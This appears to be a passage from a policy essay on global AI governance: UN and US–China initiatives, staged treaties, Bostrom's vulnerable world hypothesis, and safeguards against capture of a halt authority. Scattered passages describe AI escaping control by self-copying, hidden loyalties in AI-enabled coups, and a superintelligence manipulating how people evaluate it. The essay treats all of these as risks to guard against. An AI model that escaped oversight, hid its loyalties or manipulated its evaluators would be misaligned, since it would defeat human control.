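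*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, spoke about AI at the Security Council in September. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The statement comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. The Council has the power to make such requests binding, but Kratsios's warning there against new international structures suggests that the United States would veto any attempt to do so.

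Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a more formal arrangement three days after the briefing. He asked the General Assembly to explore a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He also suggested an institution that would do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union does for technical standards and the IAEA does for nuclear technology. According to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), Balakrishnan considered it "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. His proposal therefore differs from MIRI's treaty in aim as well as form, because development would continue alongside the safeguards.

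At a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November, hosted by the UN and Barbados, Guterres asked member states to produce a lighter framework for managing AI risks within a year. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, it would include common approaches to testing, clear safeguards, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries would adapt these to their own systems. Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

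The Bridgetown declaration is a political appeal with no firm funding. Guterres has proposed a fund with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the declaration names no donors, and there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing (Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*). The United States had planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to turn the appeal into a negotiation.

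Governments could agree on a voluntary framework within a year, but a treaty would probably take longer. UN talks on autonomous weapons, which work by consensus, began in 2014 and had produced no treaty by November 2026, when governments extended them until 2028.

### Who wants global rules?

Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". His administration mainly argues that restraint would hand the lead to China. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Washington also has reason to fear a body in which most members have no frontier companies and would lose little by restricting them.

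The claim that China would not pause may be true, but Washington can test it only by offering a mutual pause that each side could verify. The American position is also less uniform than these statements suggest. Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

China says it wants the UN at the centre and opposes "exclusive groupings". This suits its interests, because at the UN it can seek support from many developing countries, and a global body might criticise the export controls that hold back Chinese companies. The position may still be sincere, but China has not said which limits on its own developers it would accept. Other governments would learn much more from a specific offer than from its general support for the UN.

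Smaller states want a voice because they face the risks without controlling the technology. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have an off switch for the models it buys. Many countries would struggle to use such powers. Before the summit, Gill cited figures showing that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. And 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never taken part in international talks on AI.

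Supporters of "pacing the frontier" want developers to slow down until safety work and oversight catch up. Amodei's plan for this ends with a call for global cooperation. Bessent responds that the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to" (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). OpenAI's pauses showed that a company can slow down on its own, but in Gan's model its rivals would respond only partly to its restraint, so it might still want a common rule.

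The companies have not done all they could to get such a rule. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that AI companies call on governments to unite but have "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses AI. If the companies want binding limits, they could publish a draft they would accept and lobby for it in Washington.

Other executives, including the heads of Nvidia and Meta, want to go ahead at full speed, the Brussels Times reports. Nvidia earns money from every expansion of computing power, so its view should be discounted somewhat, but so should the views of frontier laboratories that might benefit from restrictions on their competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, raised a less partisan concern at the Bridgetown summit, saying that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but that its spread in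 the global South needed to speed up. Safety and faster spread are compatible if limits apply to training the most powerful new models and leave existing ones available.

Views can differ even within a company. In an essay published on 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He called on researchers to leave the "default path".

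### Does the UN know enough to regulate AI?

Drawing on the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, the blogger kolaking argues that no central planner, including a UN body, could have the knowledge it needs. The knowledge an economy depends on is local, constantly changing and scattered among millions of people, so a committee cannot collect it. Entrepreneurs can experiment, fail cheaply and correct their mistakes. A UN body has no competitors and does not have to make a profit, and it might keep its powers after the emergency that justified them. The blogger also cites the World Health Organization's slow response at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

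This is a serious objection to an agency that would decide which AI products people need or which research deserves money. It also applies to parts of a strict treaty, such as a technical body that has to classify research as safe or dangerous. The UN panel's own finding that basic research is lagging supports the objection.

The objection is much weaker against incident alerts or common tests, which do not require anyone to plan an economy. Markets also correct mistakes well only when the people who make them suffer the consequences and survive to learn from them. If a company released an uncontrollable system, everyone else could suffer the consequences. The objection is therefore a reason to give an international body narrow tasks and to let it rely on expertise in companies and national institutes. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, reaches a similar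 conclusion from a more sympathetic starting point. She told Stokel-Walker that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as monitoring AI incidents.

### From notification to limits

Bessent's stated order is to set up the incident line, then discuss protocols so that both sides agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents or cyberattacks by groups outside state control. A designer could extend this into a sequence that ends in limits:

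| Step | What the parties have to settle | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | What counts as an incident, how soon to report it and who answers | Staff answer a real or practice alert on time |
| Shared testing | Which models to test, how, and who sees the results | Both sides get similar results from the same model |
| Limits | The threshold, who can change it and how to verify it | A developer delays or alters a project to comply |

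Each step produces something needed for the next. Incident reports show which dangers are real, and shared tests give negotiators a common way to measure them. Governments also give up little in the early steps. A government that reports an accident may be embarrassed, but it does not lose its lead.

Suppose two states could make ten concessions each, and with each concession the giver loses 0.6 and the other side gains 1. If they exchange all ten at once, a state that cheats saves 6 and has no later benefits to lose. If they exchange one pair at a time and stop after any violation, a state that cheats in the first round saves only 0.6 and gives up nine later rounds worth 0.4 each, or 3.6 in total.

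The protection disappears in the last round, because a cheater has no later exchanges to lose. If both sides expect cheating in that round, they have no reason to be honest in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Avoiding a known final round can help, for instance by renewing commitments every year. The example also assumes that the parties can divide their concessions. They can share ten test results one by one, but they may have to decide all at once to stop training a model that is close to superintelligence. That decision needs verification and enforcement, which a long record of small exchanges cannot replace.

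Countries that agree on a shared test for dangerous models also need to agree on how many times to run it. Suppose two countries agree to alert each other to any model that completes an unauthorised cyberattack in more than 10 per cent of simulated runs. If the true rate is 12 per cent, an honest laboratory that does 50 runs has about a 44 per cent chance of finding a rate of 10 per cent or less. With 1,000 runs, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. Without an agreed number of runs, each country could suspect the other of hiding a dangerous model when their results differ only by chance.

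A detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon could teach someone how to make one, and a developer that knows the questions in advance can train a model to pass. Governments might therefore start by sharing methods and results from tests of less sensitive capabilities, and let trusted evaluators hold the dangerous tests.

The parties could also use the sequence as an excuse to stay on the first step. To prevent this, they could agree at the start on what would trigger the next one. For example, they might promise to begin negotiating limits within 60 days if either side's tests found a model that could escape its test environment and copy itself. Drafting those limits in advance would save time. Because dangerous capabilities could emerge before negotiations finish, negotiators should work on all three steps in parallel, even if the agreements take effect one after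 another.

### Telling progress from declarations

The number of signatures is a poor measure of progress. Ten more states joined the Finnish–Norwegian call in two months, but their signatures cannot replace those of the governments that host the leading laboratories. Attendance and leaders' attention to the subject have the same flaw, although that attention has clearly grown. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017.

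More informative signs are a text that all the necessary parties have published in the same terms, a duty specific enough for someone to break, and an office with the staff and money to carry it out. The clearest sign is that a government or company has given something up because of the agreement. The 2026 military understanding has no common text. The incident channel has a separate text on each side but no defined duty, and Bridgetown's framework does not exist yet. The UN panel has a mandate and a published report, but its task is to assess evidence, so it could fully succeed without slowing any developer.

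Commitments that require no sacrifice can still be useful early on, as the Bletchley declaration was for national testing institutes. They become a warning sign when governments repeat them without adding detail. A small but useful next step would be for the United States and China to agree on a written definition of an AI incident and hold an unannounced drill in which each side has an hour to answer the other's alert. Neither government would have to accept global regulation or slow its laboratories to take part in the drill. If they could not manage this, there would be little reason to expect them to agree on limits.

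## Keeping the governing institution safe and accountable

An agency that could stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence would need inspectors in every large data centre, good intelligence about secret projects and the means to overrule a government. A dictator would want the same things, and if one took over the agency, there might be no outside power strong enough to remove him. Its designers therefore have to protect the world from the agency as well as from AI.

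### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which developed his urn metaphor, makes the best-known case for very strong institutions. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

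The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems that affect states' vital security interests.
- People and states have very varied motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

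Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | His example | Why disaster follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few people want mass destruction, and now they can cause it |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": the state that attacks first survives almost unharmed | Powerful states have strong incentives to attack |
| 2b | "Worse global warming": the climate reacts far more strongly to emissions | Millions of people each do slight damage, which adds up |
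| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the planet | People go ahead because they misjudge the risk, however well they coordinate |

He considers four ways to make such a world safe. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe in his terms, although people can delay particular inventions. Changing people's motives would do little against easy nukes, because nobody knows how few destructive people it would take to cause devastation. If that number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning five powers of ten, halving the number of destructive people is a shift of only 0.3 of a power of ten, which cuts the chance of devastation by about 6 percentage points.

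This leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers can send police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

The race to superintelligence looks most like Type 2a. Bostrom imagines a history in which the Manhattan Project's scientists find a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion will ignite the atmosphere, and need ten more years to settle the question. American leaders would want everyone to wait, but might go ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Global governance could solve this problem. Domestic surveillance might not help, and Bostrom thinks it could even make such conflicts worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on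 states with firm control over their own people.

The hypothesis therefore gives little support for monitoring whole populations as long as dangerous AI requires a large data centre. But if the power needed keeps falling 4.8-fold a year, a training run that draws 130 megawatts today would draw about 1 kilowatt in seven and a half years. Individuals could then do the training at home, and governments would face a Type 1 problem.

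### How protection could become tyranny

Bostrom lists the dangers of his own remedies. Surveillance could help despots suppress rebellions, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better one. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. His 2013 warnings about permanent repressive regimes and oppressive security bureaucracies apply here too. Speculative risks are especially useful to such a bureaucracy because if it halts a project, nobody can disprove its claim to have prevented a disaster.

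AI could also make tyranny last longer by replacing the soldiers and officials dictators have always depended on, who might refuse an order. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill draws on research warning of AI-enabled coups, in which developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader, hide that loyalty, or give a small group sole access to the most dangerous capabilities. He thinks even a democracy could become autocratic once its economy and army no longer need human labour. The organisation that controls superintelligence might also become something like a world government without planning to, because its board would make the final decision on what the system obeys. The same could happen to a safety agency that took custody of dangerous models.

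Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, a strong agency is worth having only if it removes more existential risk than it adds. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and an agency would halve it to 5 per cent. If the chance that someone permanently captures the agency is 0.1 per cent a year, the risk of capture over a century is about 9.5 per cent, and the agency does more harm than good. At 0.03 per cent a year, the risk is about 3 per cent and the agency is worthwhile. The forum post *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk overall, even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. Nobody can estimate the risk of capture precisely enough to confirm or refute this, but the argument gives designers a strong reason to reduce the risk of capture before they add new powers.

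### When events move faster than the law

Governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up the bodies that will carry it out. Bostrom notes that opposition at home or a single reluctant country can delay this for decades, while a new danger might leave only days to respond. The European Union took about two years to go from adopting its AI Act to enforcing the rules for the most powerful models, and an intelligence explosion could begin and end in less time.

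When legislators are too slow, officials decide without them. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) gives the example of nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war was the justification for letting the US President alone order a nuclear attack, which the scholar Elaine Scarry calls a "thermonuclear monarchy". In an AI emergency, a few members of Trump's Super Intelligence Force might decide, under rules the public cannot read.

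Such powers tend to outlast the emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it became part of the legal basis for America's surveillance network. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that could use more emergency provisions had higher death tolls, after controlling for disaster severity. This is weaker evidence that emergency powers cause deaths, because badly run states may both rely on such provisions and handle disasters poorly.

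One response is to slow events down. Forethought suggests mandatory safety tests for any AI used in AI research, and keeping people essential to important decisions. A country with a clear lead could also choose not to pool its companies' chips, since pooling them would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. MacAskill expects most leaders in Washington and Beijing to want a slower pace, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten their positions. But he concedes that each would be tempted to speed up secretly, and that a law against rapid improvements in software would be hard to enforce.

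Legislators can also settle some questions before an emergency, such as who may halt a training run and on what evidence. They can safely give officials more discretion to stop work than to do anything else. A developer loses time and money if officials wrongly stop a run for a month, but that harm is much easier to undo than the harm from wrongly seizing a model or arresting its developers.

### Governing systems more capable than their governors

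Legislators can supervise a central bank because, with help from their own economists, they can judge whether it is controlling inflation. Rost argues that theories of government take this rough equality of intelligence, which he calls "cognitive comparability", for granted. To examine what happens without it, he imagines a superintelligent AI with binding authority over a limited field, such as checking compliance with treaties. In his scenario, people can override or dissolve this authority and must reauthorise it periodically. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job. He judges this arrangement on six dimensions, applying each to an existing institution first.

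| Dimension | Test | Existing example | Result for the superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Software that predicts reoffending | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself and face sanctions? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Dictators of the Roman Republic | Depends on technical progress |
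| Non-domination | Can people contest its power, even when it behaves well? | European Commission | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' objections to draft EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can everyone else cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

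Legitimacy fails because people could not follow the AI's reasoning even if better tools revealed all of it. Non-domination fails because the AI could interfere in people's lives whenever it chose, however kindly it behaved. Subsidiarity fails gradually, as legislatures hand the AI more work because it performs well, emergencies push it beyond its mandate, and problems in one field spill into the next. Resilience fails because a single authority is a single point of failure.

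Rost observes that these safeguards would stop being independent of one another. A central bank can be secretive and still answer to legislators who can replace its leaders. But if overseers cannot judge a superintelligence's work, they cannot evaluate its explanations or tell when to punish it, and citizens cannot effectively contest its decisions.

His argument applies only partly to a human agency that governs AI. Officials can stop a model's training without understanding the model, because they can cut the power. But they need to understand it when the developer asks to resume, and by then the developer may have a more capable AI preparing its case. The public would face the same problem if the agency relied on superintelligent systems that nobody outside it could check.

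Critics could also object that Rost assumes his conclusion, since he takes his standards from democratic theory and applies them to something that people by definition cannot understand. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that his framework can tell institutions apart, but it does not rule out judging a superintelligence by the outcomes it produces, as people judge a medicine they could not have invented. Rost considers judging by outcomes the most promising route to legitimacy, but he worries that a superintelligence could influence the measures people use to judge it. He also examines only a single AI, and accepts that several AIs with different aims might check one another.

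### Who defines the danger

Cremer and Kemp object that a small and unrepresentative group has defined both existential risk and its remedies. They call the dominant school of thought the "techno-utopian approach". It holds that enhanced, posthuman lives could be better than ours, that we should maximise total well-being, and that the far future should dominate present decisions. Under Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would agree, though they acknowledge that researchers have rarely surveyed the public. They add that the field depends heavily on wealthy donors and is concentrated around Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco.

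An agency's definition of catastrophe determines when it can use its emergency powers. If the definition includes technological stagnation, officials could treat a country's decision to reject AI as a threat to humanity. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the risk of extinction separately from the question of which futures are desirable, and having ordinary citizens deliberate on policies before governments adopt them.

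Defenders of the field can answer that its founders may have been right about the danger whatever their values or funding. Cremer and Kemp agree that people with many different values have reason to prevent extinction. Demand for control has also spread well beyond the original group, with 32 states behind the Finnish–Norwegian call. Cremer and Kemp describe mass surveillance as Bostrom's "preferred solution", but he declines to say in his paper whether it would be worth the dangers. Their criticism of how he presents it is fairer, because the paper's summary for policymakers gives the need for worldwide surveillance much more prominence than its drawbacks.

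Cremer and Kemp would rather ban or pause dangerous technologies than watch everyone, and they accuse the field of dismissing this option too quickly. They point to the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in that area. But a pause on AI would still need a powerful institution to carry out inspections and impose penalties.

They also expect democracy to restrain extreme measures, since voters would reject policies that endangered their own lives. Their example of the Patriot Act counts against this, because an elected legislature passed it while the public was frightened. Voters also have less reason to object when the harm falls on foreigners or future generations. Democratic approval is therefore a better safeguard when citizens set the rules calmly in advance than when they react to a disaster.

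### Safeguards and what they cost

Expiry dates keep a temporary power from becoming permanent because nobody repeals it. Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless legislators reauthorise them. Temporary terms can also attract members, as they did for Intelsat. In the example with a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of permanent capture, an agency that closed after ten years would run a total risk of only about 1 per cent.

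A calendar date may come too late if AI compresses decades of change into a few years, so MacAskill suggests that a term could also end after a certain amount of computation. For example, a mandate could expire once the world's total AI computing since the mandate began reaches ten times the first year's amount. The mandate would last ten years if annual computing stayed constant, but less than four if it doubled every year. If the expiry date is known, a developer can prepare a banned project and wait. Expiry also doesn't protect against rulers who are already strong enough to ignore the date.

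Dividing powers makes capture harder, because a would-be dictator has to control several bodies. MacAskill recommends that armed forces buy AI from more than one provider, and that several branches of government oversee it. Dividing powers can also lead to more mistakes, depending on the voting rule. Suppose three bodies judge independently whether to halt a training run, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If all three must agree, they will fail to order 27 per cent of justified halts. If any one of them can order a halt, they will stop 27 per cent of harmless runs. If two must agree, each error rate falls to about 3 per cent. That reduction is smaller if all three rely on the same measurements, as the layers of the White House Accord might.

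Limits on surveillance protect dissidents and ordinary privacy. An agency could monitor large groups of chips without reading anyone's messages, but it would miss small projects. Bostrom considers building a mass surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused until a danger appears. He accepts that even this would make oppression more likely, since a later government could switch it on. Cremer and Kemp add that the organisations most likely to create catastrophic technologies, such as armed forces and large technology firms, often control the surveillance too. Cameras in citizens' homes would not reveal a secret military AI project, so for now inspecting data centres offers more protection with less intrusion.

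Representation makes it harder for a few governments or experts to define the danger to suit themselves. But larger bodies take longer to decide, are worse at keeping secrets, and divide power in ways that leading states may reject. If organisers drew 1,000 people by lot from the world's population, about 42 would be American, and the US government would be very unlikely to let them decide what happens to its laboratories. The assembly could more plausibly advise on broad questions, such as how much risk is acceptable, and leave urgent decisions to a body with weighted votes.

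Courts can stop an agency from exceeding its mandate or punishing its critics. But they can be slow. Anthropic, for example, took roughly six months to overturn its supply-chain label. Courts may also lack the information they need. Rost describes a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult software that predicts reoffending, even though its developer kept the workings secret. The court settled for warnings about the software's limits. A court that reviews an AI agency would need the right to see confidential evidence. If the agency ordered an urgent halt, the court could let the order take effect immediately and review it within days.

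AI advisers could make oversight faster, but overseers could come to depend on them. MacAskill wants citizens to have superintelligent advisers that help them keep power widely distributed. The Wisconsin court allowed the software to inform a sentence but not to determine it, which works only while judges can still form their own view. If every adviser came from one developer, a hidden loyalty or a shared error could mislead the agency, the court and the public at once. Using advisers from rival developers would reduce this risk, though resolving their disagreements would take longer.

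### An emergency power to halt training

Suppose a treaty lets the director of an international agency halt all training runs above 10^26 operations for 30 days if there is evidence that a model is escaping human control. The halt ends automatically unless the agency's council renews it. A developer reports that a model in training has copied itself to an outside server, and the director halts every covered run the same day. A court confirms within three days that the evidence meets the treaty's standard, and independent evaluators have until day 25 to report.

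The director could abuse this power by exaggerating weak evidence to help a favoured country. A government or company that was behind its rivals could plant false evidence, then use the halt to catch up. Because the order stops every covered run, the director could not single out one project, but the country with the most advanced project would still lose most. Officials could also declare a new emergency whenever the last one expired, so the treaty should limit the total length of halts, for instance to 240 days in any two years, unless member states ratify an extension.

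Blocking a renewal may be even easier than abusing the power, because a government that wants training to resume only has to withhold its vote. If renewal requires both the United States and China to agree, either could end the halt. The country with the more advanced model would have the stronger motive, especially if it believed it was a few weeks from success.

Suppose each country supports a justified renewal 90 per cent of the time and an unjustified one 10 per cent of the time, and that all their decisions are independent. The choice of rule then has a large effect:

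| Who has to agree | Length of each renewal | Chance that a justified halt lasts 210 days | Chance that an unjustified halt gets its first renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries | 30 days | 28% | 1% |
| Both countries | 90 days | 66% | 1% |
| Either country | 30 days | 94% | 19% |

Longer renewals make a justified halt more likely to last, but a mistaken renewal does more damage. Letting either country renew the halt protects best against a premature restart, but it lets each country hold back the other. A government that refuses one renewal would probably refuse the next, so frequent votes may do less harm than the table suggests.

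A compromise would be to make renewal progressively harder. The first renewal could require approval from only one of the two leading countries and a majority of the other members, which would give evaluators time to finish their work. Later renewals could require approval from both countries and a published account of the evidence. The evaluators should not report to the director, since a director who controlled their findings could frighten the council into renewing.

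The treaty should also forbid the agency from using or copying a model it has halted. Otherwise, a director could stop a developer who is close to building superintelligence and then take the system for himself.
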